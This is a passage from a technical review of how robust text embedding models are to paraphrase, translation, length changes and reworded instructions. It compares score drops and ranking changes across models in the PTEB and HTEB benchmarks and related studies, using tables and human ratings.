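The gain on STS22 comes mostly from embeddinggemma-300m, which improved by 5.16 points. The other four models lost 0.63 points on average, still the smallest loss among the nine datasets, so paraphrase may well affect long articles less than single sentences. But one dataset isn't enough to separate the effect of length from the other ways news articles differ. Comparing short and long texts within the same dataset would be a better test. Frank and Afli did this for the language models that served as judges, but not for the embedding models.

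The theory doesn't clearly predict an advantage for long texts here either. The proven bounds are for a fixed number of replaced words, but a paraphraser rewrites the whole text, so it may replace a similar share of the words in short and long texts.

### Model size

PTEB tests three sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model on the English STS datasets, and the larger ones are not less sensitive to paraphrase. Qwen3 is the only model family it tests at several sizes.

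| Parameters | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.42 | 77.19 | 4.23 |
| 4 billion | 84.26 | 78.72 | 5.54 |
| 8 billion | 84.90 | 79.87 | 5.03 |

The smallest model's score drops least, but it is still the lowest on the paraphrases. The drop is smallest even as a percentage (5.2%, against 6.6% and 5.9%), so the lower starting score does not account for the difference. Paraphrasing shrinks the largest model's lead over the smallest from 3.5 points to 2.7. The largest model takes about twice as long to embed the texts and needs 14.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.1 for the smallest.

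Adding parameters did not remove the problem in these three models. However, results from one model family on one type of task are too limited to show that small models are more robust. Frank and Afli later found in HTEB that the gap between original and transformed texts persisted across sizes in three model families.

### Rewording the instruction

Many current embedding models take an instruction along with the text, such as "Retrieve semantically similar text." The instruction specifies which kind of similarity matters, and users can phrase it however they like. PTEB rewords only the texts, while Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, reworded only the instruction.

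Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on eleven English datasets for retrieval, classification, clustering and STS. For each dataset, three language models each wrote 15 instructions, and about 40 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The instructions averaged eight words. They ran every model with every instruction and compared the results with the model's published MTEB score, which is based on one instruction per task.

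The spread of scores here is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median spread for each model lies between 2% and 6%. For a dataset with an average score of 70, a spread of 4% is a standard deviation of 2.8 points. So changing the instruction typically moves a score about as much as paraphrasing all the texts does in PTEB, but it can raise the score as well as lower it.

In some cases the spread was much larger, reaching 30 to 45% on individual tasks for the three English BGE models. Their default instruction is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", and the benchmark uses it even for classifying the sentiment of tweets. On that task and two others, these models' published scores were well below their scores with most of the new instructions. Most models' published scores, however, were above the median for the new instructions. A developer who tries several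 phrasings and reports the best score would produce this pattern without intending to mislead anyone.

However, not all of these instructions are paraphrases of one another. On AmazonCounterfactual, the KaLM model scored 95.8 with its best instruction, which mentions Amazon reviews and counterfactual detection, and 80.8 with its worst, "Assign a category to this text:". The worst instruction omits what the categories are about, so part of the 15-point difference comes from missing information rather than wording. The study measures how much results depend on which reasonable instruction a user writes, which is a broader question than robustness to paraphrase.

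The effect on rankings depends on who chooses the instructions. If one party gave a favoured model its best instruction and every competitor its worst, any of the six models could come first, including the smallest BGE model, which is last by default. No real leaderboard works like that, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present it as an upper bound. They report that in the more realistic case, where one developer picks the best instruction for its model and the others keep their defaults, the largest BGE model climbs from fifth place to third. But when they resampled the tasks and instructions to estimate the uncertainty, its average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90, so a single developer's influence looks small.

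Language models wrote the instructions, which might have made them unrepresentative. To check this, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen wrote ten more per task by hand for the BGE models and found mostly similar scores. None of the tested models has more than 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Irrelevant instructions

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested how much the content of an instruction matters, rather than just its wording, with eight models and about 50 instructions. Some instructions fit the task, others belong to different tasks, such as grouping documents by topic or writing a creative story, and a few are random typing, such as "asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm". The two datasets were ARCChallenge, where the model has to find the answers to science questions, and Tatoeba, where it has to find the translations of English sentences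 in eight languages.

Content alone did not decide the scores. Seven of the instructions fit ARCChallenge, but only one to four of them ranked in the top seven, depending on the model. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models in the test, one of the random strings was among the best instructions. Still, the fitting instructions as a group scored significantly higher than the others for all eight models on Tatoeba and for seven of the eight on ARCChallenge. The exception was again embeddinggemma-300m. Myntti and colleagues gave every model its instructions in the same format, which is not the one Google recommends for this model.

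A nonsense instruction can score well because it barely changes the query's embedding. Myntti and colleagues measured how far adding each instruction moves that embedding (its embedding drift). On ARCChallenge, for seven of the eight models, the instructions that caused the least drift tended to give the best scores, with rank correlations between drift and score of −0.59 to −0.85. A model may therefore be stable when its instruction is reworded simply because it doesn't follow instructions closely.

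Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because their collections contain only the kind of text the task asks for. When every candidate is an answer, a model can find the right one by picking the text most similar to the question. Myntti and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase every question and added the paraphrases to the collection. The answer is still the correct result, and retrieving a paraphrased question counts as an error.

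On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first for 72.4% of questions before these additions and 1.4% after. Adding the same number of unrelated questions lowered the figure only to 68.5%, so the larger collection explains little of the drop. On Tatoeba, the best result of multilingual-e5-large-instruct fell only from 99.4% to 95.4%, and Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-0.6b did about as well. The best results of the other six models fell to between 25% and 67%.

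This failure also suggests that a paraphrase can lower a model's score even when its embedding stays close to the original's. The Qwen3 model nearly always places a reworded question closer to the original than it places the correct answer, so it captures the similarity between paraphrases very well. Yet it lost 4.23 points on PTEB's STS datasets.

Myntti and colleagues partly fixed this problem by further training the Qwen3 model on pairs in which the paraphrase was the right result under one instruction and a wrong one under another. On SQuAD with added paraphrases, the retrained model ranked the right paragraph first for 47.0% of questions, up from 1.4%. Without the added paraphrases, that share fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. The improvement hardly transferred to new material. On ARCChallenge with added paraphrases, the retrained model ranked the right answer first for 0.3% of questions,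 up from zero.

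## Paraphrase, backtranslation, length changes and translation compared

On English datasets, translating the input lowers embedding models' scores about four times as much, on average, as rewording it in English. The loss from translation varies widely between models. One model built for English loses 31 points, while the best multilingual models lose about 5, slightly less than they lose when the text is made longer or shorter. These figures come from HTEB, in which Frank and Afli tested every model on the same datasets under eight transformations, so the losses are easier to compare than those from separate studies of paraphrase and translation.

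### How HTEB works

HTEB groups its transformations into three families.

- The lexical and stylistic family contains paraphrase, backtranslation and style change, which makes a formal text informal or an informal text formal.
- The length family contains expansion, which adds detail, summarization, and summarised expansion, which expands a text and then summarizes the result.
- The language family contains same-target translation and cross-translation.

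Translations go into Spanish, French, German, Turkish or Arabic. With only three runs, the results for same-target translation depend partly on which languages are selected. All five are major languages, so HTEB does not show how much translation into a language such as Yoruba would lower scores.

Frank and Afli chose the transformation model from 16 open language models. They had each model rewrite the sentences of STSB, a standard STS dataset, and counted failures such as an unchanged text, an answer in the wrong language or a summary longer than the original. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which also wrote PTEB's paraphrases, failed least often, in 3.0% of cases. The 12-billion-parameter version failed in 35.5%, nearly always by answering in the wrong language. When the five best models rated one another's output, the larger Gemma narrowly came first, with 4.45 out of 5 against 4.43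 for the runner-up.

Frank and Afli tested 11 embedding models on the benchmark's 19 English datasets and nine on its 13 multilingual datasets. Four models were in both groups, so they tested 16 in all. Together, the datasets cover 42 languages, including French, Japanese, Zulu and Tigrinya.

In retrieval and reranking, Gemma rewrites only the queries, so translating them tests matching across languages. In the other tasks, Gemma rewrites all the texts that the embedding model compares, groups or labels. Translating both sentences of an STS pair into the same language therefore tests only how well the embedding model handles that language.

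The total HTEB score is the average of the three family scores, so the two kinds of translation together count as much as the three lexical and stylistic changes.

### Average losses on English datasets

Averaged over the 11 models, scores on the English datasets fall by 4.07 points under lexical and stylistic transformations, 5.04 under length transformations and 16.12 under language transformations. All eight transformations lower scores by a statistically significant amount.

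Frank and Afli report average drops for each single transformation for three models. All-MPNet is a small English model, and Jina v5 and Qwen3-8B are multilingual. The original texts average 23.5 words.

| Transformation | Average length in words | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | 22.0 | 2.96 |
| Expansion | 101.6 | 3.90 |
| Paraphrase | 21.8 | 3.95 |
| Style change | 25.2 | 5.85 |
| Summarised expansion | 25.4 | 6.16 |
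| Summarization | 8.7 | 6.36 |
| Same-target translation | 22.6 | 11.34 |
| Cross-translation | 22.3 | 16.53 |

Backtranslation does the least damage, which fits the prediction that a change keeping most of the words should do less damage than a thorough paraphrase. About 5.5% of the backtranslations were identical to the original, so those cases did not test the models' robustness. However, the order of backtranslation and paraphrase is uncertain, because backtranslation did more damage than paraphrase when Frank and Afli used a smaller Qwen3 model to transform the text.

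A change of style lowers performance about 50% more than a paraphrase does. It often replaces everyday words with formal ones, or the reverse, as when "Where is my card?" becomes "I am writing to enquire about the status of my card." Training pairs may rarely combine such different registers, which would give the model little chance to learn that the difference doesn't matter. HTEB does not test this explanation.

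Length alone does not seem to explain why some length changes lower scores. Expansion makes the texts more than four times as long but lowers scores no more than a paraphrase does. An expanded text can still contain everything in the original, and Gemma is prompted to use similar words. Summarised expansion brings the texts back almost to their original length, yet it lowers scores by 2.2 points more than a paraphrase. Its two steps change the content, because the first adds new details and the second may keep some of those and drop original ones.

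Cross-translation lowers scores by about 5 points more than same-target translation in this group, probably because the compared texts can end up in different languages. The difference is smaller for Jina v5 alone, whose score drops 4.5 points under same-target translation and 6.3 under cross-translation.

### Why expansion is not strictly meaning-preserving

To expand a text, HTEB prompts the language model to add "more details, context, and elaboration" while keeping the core meaning. On average, Gemma adds 78 words to a text of about 24. The original doesn't contain enough information for that many more words, so Gemma has to invent some of what it adds.

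Expanding the two sentences of an STS pair can make them less alike to a careful reader, even when each expansion is faithful to its source. "A man is playing a guitar" might become a sentence about an elderly man who plays a slow tune on his porch at dusk, while "A man is singing and playing a guitar" might become a description of a performer at a crowded festival. If a model correctly gives the expanded pair a lower similarity score, the benchmark counts this as an error.

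Whether an added detail matters depends on the task. A bank customer's question about a missing card belongs to the same category even if Gemma adds that the card was due last Tuesday. In search, an invented detail can narrow the request, so a document that answered the original question may no longer fully answer the new one. Expansion therefore comes close to preserving meaning for many classification datasets, but often doesn't for similarity ratings and search. Human raters gave expansion the highest quality rating of all the transformations, but they were asked only whether the core meaning had survived.

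Summarization has the opposite problem. Gemma's summaries contain 37% as many words as the originals, and some of the missing words carried information. One example in the prompt shortens "Where is my card?" to "Card location?", which loses almost nothing. A 24-word sentence about a clinical trial would be harder to cut to nine words without losing information. The drops for the length family therefore reflect both a lack of robustness and reasonable responses to changed content, and HTEB cannot separate the two.

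### Losses depend on the model

The table shows the total scores on the English datasets, ordered by the score on the original texts.

| Embedding model | Original texts | Transformed texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 73.34 | 66.03 | 7.31 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 73.00 | 67.70 | 5.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.77 | 67.28 | 5.49 |
| Jina v5 | 71.50 | 66.50 | 5.00 |
| Stella-400M | 71.04 | 59.12 | 11.92 |
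| Jasper-600M | 70.78 | 62.98 | 7.80 |
| MXBAI-Large | 70.75 | 57.46 | 13.29 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 67.28 | 60.83 | 6.45 |
| All-MPNet | 67.09 | 53.92 | 13.17 |
| All-MiniLM | 66.36 | 53.88 | 12.48 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 63.17 | 58.85 | 4.32 |

The four models that lose 12 to 13 points (Stella, MXBAI, All-MPNet and All-MiniLM) are all small models built for English. All-MPNet shows how translation alone can produce such a total. It loses 4.25 points in the lexical and stylistic family, 4.52 in the length family and 30.75 in the language family:

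(4.25 + 4.52 + 30.75) / 3 = 13.17

Translation accounts for 78% of the sum. Without the language family, the average drop would be 4.39 points. On English rewording, All-MPNet is no more fragile than much larger multilingual models. Jina v5 and Qwen3-8B also lose about 4.3 points on average in the lexical and stylistic family. When the length changes, they lose about 5.9 points, more than All-MPNet does. They still score higher on the reworded texts because they start 4 to 6 points ahead. All-MPNet's total of 13.17 is therefore not useful to a company that handles only English text.

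The eleven models lose an average of 16.12 points under translation, but the losses differ widely between two groups. Jina v5, F2LLM-v2-4B and Qwen3-8B lose only 5.2 to 5.7 points, slightly less than they lose when the length changes. The other eight models lose about 20 points on average.

This strongly supports the prediction that translation hurts English-centred models far more than multilingual ones. The models between the two groups fit it too. According to *LUSIFER* (2025), most embedding models built on large language models start from English-centred ones and are trained mainly on English or other languages with plenty of text. Such a model is trained on some German and Spanish, but on few examples that teach it to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. NV-Embed-v2, which is built this way, ranks first on the original texts but fourth on the transformed ones.

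But the English models are also smaller and mostly older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. All-MPNet's 31-point loss is probably too large for model size alone to explain.

Frank and Afli also checked whether a model's pattern of losses depends on the choice of datasets. They split the datasets at random into two halves 1,000 times, keeping the mix of tasks similar, and compared how the models ranked in each half. On the English datasets, the median rank correlation was 0.82 for the length family, 0.92 for the lexical and stylistic family and 0.96 for the language family. A high correlation is easy to get for the language family, where some models lose six times as much as others. The correlation for length is more informative because the models differ less there.

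For a quick check before choosing a model, Frank and Afli recommend testing paraphrase together with either expansion or summarization, and adding translation only if the system will handle several languages. This avoids the problem with All-MPNet's total, but the results for style change suggest that a paraphrase test alone may understate how much informal writing affects the scores.

### Losses by task

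In PTEB, Frank and Afli found that the largest drop was in classification, but they had only one English dataset for most tasks, while HTEB has up to three. The table shows the total drop averaged over seven models. It excludes the small English models because their large translation losses would dominate the average.

| Task | English datasets | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 1 | 8.45 |
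| Retrieval | 3 | 7.42 |
| STS | 2 | 7.17 |
| Pair classification | 3 | 7.14 |
| Clustering | 3 | 7.11 |
| Classification | 3 | 4.69 |
| Reranking | 3 | 3.07 |
| Semantic relatedness | 1 | 1.97 |

In HTEB, classification has among the smallest losses. Scores still fall by 7.0 points on Banking77, the classification dataset used in PTEB, but by only 4.1 on a dataset of voice assistant commands and 3.0 on AmazonCounterfactual. The high classification loss in PTEB was therefore at least partly due to Banking77. The two benchmarks are not fully comparable, because HTEB's totals also include translation and length changes.

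Retrieval shows the opposite pattern. In HTEB, scores drop by 6.3 points on ArguAna, PTEB's only English retrieval dataset, by 11.7 on a search test with questions from a gaming forum, and by 4.2 on SciFact, whose queries are scientific claims. The forum questions are the closest of the three to ordinary search queries, so PTEB's small retrieval loss was probably an underestimate.

The summarization result in the top row should be read with caution. The task scores machine-written summaries by their similarity to human-written ones and measures how well those scores correlate with human ratings. The seven models reach only about 36 on the original texts, so a drop of 8.45 removes almost a quarter of an already weak correlation.

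Some models also lose more accuracy on particular datasets than their averages suggest. Jina v5 has the second-smallest total drop, after Llama-Nemotron-8B, but its accuracy on Banking77 falls from 92.0% to 79.6%, the largest loss of the seven. F2LLM-v2-4B loses only 4.8 points on the same dataset.

### Models that gain from translation

The average drop is 2.0 points on the 13 multilingual datasets and 8.4 on the English ones, and part of the gap seems to come from the datasets themselves. Changing the length lowers scores most for six of the nine models, changing the language for two, and changing the wording or style for one. Only three of the eight transformations shift scores consistently in one direction. The individual changes have median sizes between 1.4 and 3.8 points, but some are gains, which partly cancel the losses.

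Two models, Jina v5 and Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet, score higher on average after both kinds of translation. The latter is an older model trained, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, on translated sentences in more than 50 languages. Llama-Nemotron-8B gains 2 points from same-target translation.

A possible explanation is that translation moves texts into languages the model handles better. All five target languages are major ones, while many source texts are in languages such as Zulu, Hausa or Odia. Sentence Transformers lists Turkish, one of the targets, among the older model's training languages, but not Zulu, Xhosa, Yoruba, Swahili or Tamil.

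If the explanation is right, a model should score higher on datasets in languages it handles badly and lower on datasets in languages it handles well. Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet does both. Its total score rises by almost 3 points on Zulu news and by about 2 on news in 16 mostly African languages. It falls by 3.6 points on Arabic reranking and by 5.3 on STS17, which contains sentence pairs in major languages such as Spanish, German and Korean.

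Another test is to compare models on the same dataset. IndicCrosslingualSTS pairs English sentences with sentences in twelve Indian languages. The table orders the models by their original score on this dataset and shows their drops on STS17 for comparison. A negative drop means the score increased.

| Embedding model | Original score, Indian languages | Drop, Indian languages | Drop, STS17 |
|---|---|---|---|
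| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 27.5 | −3.7 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet | 32.8 | −2.7 | 5.3 |
| GTE-Multilingual | 40.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Multilingual-E5-Large | 43.2 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Harrier-270M | 43.9 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Jina v5 | 46.3 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 53.4 | 13.1 | 5.5 |

On the Indian languages, models with higher original scores tend to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between original score and drop. The two lowest-scoring models are the only ones that gain, and the highest-scoring model loses the most. Hindi sentiment classification shows a similar pattern. Jina v5 has by far the lowest original score, 70.3, and gains 3.1 points, while Qwen3-8B has the highest, 87.4, and loses 1.4.

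This evidence favours the explanation but is not conclusive. The scores for single datasets combine all three families, so they do not isolate the effect of translation. Llama-Nemotron-8B also gains from expansion, which may explain part of its improvement. Low scores cannot fall as far as high ones, and models with lower scores tend to lose less on STS17 as well. But no model gains on STS17, so this limit cannot explain the gains on the Indian languages.

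Same-target translation also makes IndicCrosslingualSTS easier because the model no longer has to match two languages. For example, an English–Tamil pair becomes a French–French pair. That would help a model whether or not it knows Tamil. If this effect were large, the strong models should have gained too, unless losses from other transformations outweighed the gain.

Results on Arabic reranking don't fit the explanation. F2LLM-v2-4B gains 4.7 points there, although Gemma rewrites only the queries. Translating a query while the documents stay in Arabic should make matching harder. Perhaps expanded queries help this model, or Gemma's rewrites are clearer than the original questions.

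Even where the explanation holds, part of the gain comes from Gemma. Translating a Zulu headline into German relies on Gemma's ability to process Zulu, and the embedding model then encodes the German text. A developer could use this by translating texts from poorly covered languages before embedding them, but for the stronger models in the table that would probably do more harm than good. Translation results for each dataset, sorted by how much of each language a model saw in training, would test the explanation better than HTEB's totals can.

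### Changes in the ranking of models

A score drop matters less to someone choosing a model if every model loses the same amount. Frank and Afli therefore compared the ranking of the models on original and transformed texts, using Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, this measure checks whether the better one on the original texts is still better after the transformation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

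τ is 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so a τ of 0.80 means about 5 pairs swap places, and a τ of 0.37 means about 17 do. Frank and Afli calculated τ for each dataset and averaged the results.

| Transformation | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Style change | 0.67 | 0.78 |
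| Summarization | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Summarised expansion | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Expansion | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Same-target translation | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Cross-translation | 0.37 | 0.65 |

On the English datasets, τ is 0.74 for lexical and stylistic changes, 0.62 for length changes and 0.37 for language changes. On the multilingual datasets, the figures are 0.82, 0.64 and 0.66.

Backtranslation changes the rankings least in both settings, and Frank and Afli treat it as a near-identity baseline. Yet about one pair of models in ten swaps places on the English datasets. Many models score nearly the same on a single dataset, so even a slight change can reverse their order. Some of the reshuffling under the other transformations must have the same cause.

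Expansion and summarization show why score drops and ranking changes need to be measured separately. Summarization lowers scores by 6.36 points in the group of three models but changes the rankings relatively little. Expansion lowers scores by only 3.90 points but changes the rankings more than any other transformation that keeps the language, and more than translation on the multilingual datasets. This is probably because models differ more in how they respond to added text. Llama-Nemotron-8B gains 2.5 points from expansion on the English datasets, while most other models lose points.

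Translation changes the model rankings on English datasets, and much of that change probably comes from English models falling below multilingual ones. Translation changes the rankings much less on the multilingual datasets, where every model has some training in several languages.

Rankings based on averages over many datasets are more stable than rankings on single datasets. In the English comparison, nine of the 55 model pairs change order between the original and the transformed average. On the multilingual datasets, four of 36 pairs do, and F2LLM-v2-4B stays in first place. Someone choosing a model for one specific task can therefore expect larger changes in ranking than the overall averages show.

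### Model size

PTEB found that larger Qwen3 models were no more robust to paraphrase than smaller ones. HTEB uses the English datasets to extend the comparison to all eight transformations and three model families: Qwen3, F2LLM-v2 and Microsoft's Harrier. The largest Harrier model has 27 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the smallest.

Larger models score higher on both the original and the transformed texts, so they are usually the better choice for reworded text. Rewording still lowers their scores about as much as it lowers those of smaller models, by around 5 points in most cases.

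As models grow, their scores in the language family improve disproportionately, so they lose less from translation. If the total gap still stays about the same, the losses from rewording or length changes must grow slightly. That would agree with PTEB, where the smallest Qwen3 model lost least from paraphrase. One explanation is that a larger model can store more about each language but can also represent finer differences of wording. HTEB does not test this, and three model families with similar training methods are too few for a general rule.

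### Llama-Nemotron-8B's low starting score

Llama-Nemotron-8B has the smallest total drop on the English datasets, 4.32 points, and its average score does not fall on the multilingual ones. Frank and Afli describe it as robust to changes in length. Expansion raises its score by 2.5 points on the English datasets and by 4.7 on the multilingual ones.

Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B's starting score should be treated with caution, as should embeddinggemma-300m's in PTEB. In HTEB, it ranks last of 11 models on the original English texts and eighth of nine on the multilingual ones. Its developers at Nvidia, however, report in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) that it ranked first on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard on October 21, 2025. HTEB and MTEB use different datasets, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On STSB, the model scores 72.5 in HTEB, while each of the other ten scores at least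 83. On TwitterSemEval, where the task is to recognize tweets with the same meaning, it scores 54.1, while all the others except the small English models score at least 72.

The instructions may explain the model's gains from longer text. Frank and Afli chose them for each model from small trial runs and the developers' recommendations, then kept them fixed. They caution that their scores may differ from published ones. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimate that trying even a small set of instructions can raise a score by up to 10 points, though they tested only much smaller models. If an unsuitable instruction distorts short texts more than long ones, expanding the texts would reduce the distortion and look like an improvement. Running the model again with several instructions would show whether the gains persist.

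The model's small average drop also includes some large losses. Its score falls by 18.3 points, from 75.4 to 57.1, on a dataset of duplicate technical questions, and cross-translation lowers its average score on the English datasets by 12.6 points. It gains 2.2 points on TwitterSemEval, where its original score is lowest relative to the other models. After all the transformations, it still ranks only eighth of 11 on the English datasets, so on these results its stability is not a good reason to choose it.

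## Whether the losses come from the rewrites, the benchmarks or the models

A lower score on reworded text can have causes other than a failure of the embedding model. The rewrite may have changed the meaning, so the old label no longer fits. The size of the loss may also depend on which language model did the rewriting. Or the original score may have been too high because the embedding model had learned from a familiar English dataset. In PTEB and HTEB, changes in meaning and the choice of rewriting model probably both contribute to the losses. They can't explain all of them, because embedding models that score equally well on the original texts sometimes lose very different amounts on the same rewrites.

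### Human ratings of the rewrites

For PTEB, Frank and Afli collected two similarity ratings, from 0 to 5, for each of 50 paraphrases in each of eight languages. They had set a minimum mean of 3 beforehand, and every language met it. The means ranged from 3.34 in Hausa to 4.43 in Arabic, with an overall mean of 4.05.

The mean rating can be high even when a minority of the paraphrases are bad. In Hausa, 13% of the pairs were rated 0, and 30% were rated below 3. In Swahili and French, 16% were rated below 3. The French result is surprising for such a widely used language. Stricter raters may partly explain it, since different people rated each language.

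A small minority of faulty paraphrases is enough to cause a typical score drop. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy on Banking77 by about 6 points, and the whole loss could arise if 6% of the paraphrased questions no longer fitted their category. Only language models rated the paraphrases of PTEB's English datasets, so human ratings can't rule this out.

HTEB has human ratings for English. Three people judged each of 100 rewrites per transformation, once for quality and once for fluency, for a total of 4,800 ratings. Quality, rated from 1 to 5, means how well the rewrite carries out the transformation while keeping the meaning. A smaller study did the same for Spanish source texts, with 1,200 ratings.

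| Transformation | Quality, English | Quality, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 4.36 | 4.07 |
| Translation (both kinds) | 4.28 | 4.24 |
| Backtranslation | 4.10 | 3.63 |
| Paraphrase | 4.07 | 4.10 |
| Style change | 3.95 | 3.63 |
| Summarization | 3.87 | 3.97 |
| Summarised expansion | 3.83 | 3.90 |

All the means are above the required 3. The Spanish figures are less certain because most of them are based on only 20 texts, and the raters hardly agreed about summarised expansion. Frank and Afli also found signs that some crowd workers had used language models for their answers. Wherever possible, Frank and Afli recruited people whose work they could assess themselves.

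In English, transformations with lower ratings tend to cause larger losses. Among the six that keep the text in English, backtranslation, expansion and paraphrase have the highest ratings and the smallest losses. The rank correlation between rating and loss is −0.89. Six transformations are too few to be conclusive, and a low rating can also mean that a rewrite missed the requested style. Still, this pattern would be expected if part of the loss came from lost meaning.

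### Whether sentence pairs keep their labels

An STS label rates how similar two sentences are, so rewriting both can make the label wrong even if each rewrite is acceptable. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a piano" could become "Someone is strumming a guitar" and "A pianist is performing". Each rewrite keeps the gist of its original, but the new sentences have less in common than the old ones.

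Frank and Afli tested this on 50 sentence pairs from STSB. Each worker rated how similar the two sentences in a pair were, before and after a transformation, on the dataset's scale from 0 to 5. The table shows the average distances between these ratings and the gold labels, the human ratings published with the dataset.

| Transformation | Pairs | Original to gold | Transformed to gold | Transformed to original |
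|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Summarised expansion | 50 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Same-target translation | 40 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.45 |

Ratings of paraphrased pairs are no further from the gold labels than ratings of the originals, and ratings of translated pairs are only slightly further. Rewriting therefore adds little to the ordinary disagreement between two groups of raters, though that disagreement is large enough to hide a real change.

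A rough calculation shows how much it could conceal. Suppose the true similarities in the dataset have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and paraphrasing shifts them at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a perfect model's correlation with the old labels would then shrink by the factor

1 / √(1 + 0.5² / 1.5²) ≈ 0.95

The shift would lower a model's score of 88 by about 4.5 points, as much as the average drop on this dataset in PTEB, but would raise the distance from the gold labels only from 0.79 to about 0.88. The observed distance of 0.74 is evidence against such a large shift, but with 50 pairs, chance alone could change the distance by 0.1.

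PTEB's scores for individual models put a tighter limit on how much of the loss changed meaning can explain. All-MPNet and E5-Mistral-7B score almost the same on the original STSB sentences (83.4 and 84.6), but on the same paraphrases All-MPNet loses 8.5 points and E5-Mistral loses 2.6. If the paraphrases changed the true similarities, that should have lowered both scores by about the same amount, so it can explain only about 2.6 points of All-MPNet's loss. It could explain more if paraphrasing also helped E5-Mistral in some way, which is possible because E5-Mistral gained a point on another dataset, STS15. Even so, most of All-MPNet's loss must come from the model.

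The results for summarised expansion also suggest that models fail on rewrites that people handle well. It changed people's similarity ratings less than paraphrase did (0.41 against 0.65) but lowered embedding models' scores more (6.16 points against 3.95). The comparison is loose because different workers rated each transformation and the score drops come from all the English datasets.

The study does not cover cross-translation, style change, summarization or plain expansion, or any task other than STS. Expansion is the most serious omission, because Gemma invents details.

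### Rated quality and embedding drift

Frank and Afli conclude that HTEB's score drops are not primarily artefacts of poor rewrites. They used Jina v5 to measure the embedding drift of the rated texts. If poor rewrites caused the drift, texts with lower quality ratings should drift more. The rank correlation between quality and drift is about −0.2 for most transformations, −0.47 for backtranslation and +0.03 for summarised expansion.

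The result shows that embeddings change substantially even when people consider a rewrite faithful. It is weaker evidence about what causes the score drops, for three reasons.

- Most ratings are high, and the raters agreed only moderately. When a measurement varies little and contains a lot of noise, its correlation with anything else will be low, even if the true relationship is strong.
- The correlation concerns differences between texts. If every summary lost about the same amount of information, quality would not predict drift, even though lost information caused all of it.
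- A few badly damaged texts could cause most of the errors without an unusually large drift.

A more direct test would leave out the low-rated rewrites and recompute the scores. The rated sample is too small for this because it has about 100 texts per transformation, spread over 19 datasets.

The correlation may be stronger for backtranslation because a backtranslation usually stays close to the original unless the translation went wrong, so a large drift often indicates an error. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording, so a large drift is weaker evidence of poor quality. Backtranslations that match the original word for word also add to the correlation, but they make up 5.5% of cases, so they can explain only a small part of it.

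Before these benchmarks existed, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, tried to separate faulty rewrites from faulty models without new human ratings. They call a property p, such as topic or sentiment, invariant under a transformation t if

p(t(a)) = p(a)

for every text a. Their method compares the true labels of a set of texts with a classifier's predictions for the originals and for the transformed versions. If both sets of predictions lean the same way, they blame the classifier. If the lean appears only after the transformation, they blame the transformation.

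Translating Spanish tweets into English left their predicted sentiment almost unchanged, but translating German reviews into English raised the share that a classifier attributed to men from 49% to 61%. Men had written half of the reviews. Paraphrasing English tweets sharply reduced the number that a classifier labelled as hateful. In one example, the paraphrasing tool had removed an insulting adjective.

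Rewriting can evidently remove what a label depends on. But the classifier in these tests used sentence embeddings, so fewer hateful predictions could also mean that the embeddings failed to capture hatred once it was reworded. Bianchi and colleagues rely on the classifier to test the rewrites, while Frank and Afli rely on the rewrites to test embedding models. People have to label the rewritten texts again to determine whether the rewrites or the embedding model caused a change in predictions.

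### A different transformation model

Frank and Afli first compared the drops caused by their three candidate paraphrasers on STSB. Gemma, which changes the most words, caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models. Qwen3 caused the smallest drop for four of the five. Frank and Afli describe Qwen3 as changing the fewest words, but gpt-oss changed fewer on average over all nine STS datasets. Each paraphraser ran only once. Gemma's paraphrases also had the lowest similarity ratings, so its larger drops could come from new words, changes of meaning or both.

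For HTEB, Frank and Afli repeated the English tests on three embedding models, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the transformation model. The table shows the average drops next to the quality ratings that language models had given to STSB sentences rewritten by both transformation models.

| Transformation | Drop, Gemma | Drop, Qwen3 | Rating, Gemma | Rating, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 3.95 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
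| Backtranslation | 2.96 | 4.40 | 4.29 | 3.93 |
| Style change | 5.85 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 4.13 |
| Expansion | 3.90 | 2.73 | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Summarization | 6.36 | 1.32 | 4.14 | 4.57 |
| Summarised expansion | 6.16 | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Same-target translation | 11.34 | 12.18 | 4.71 | 4.06 |
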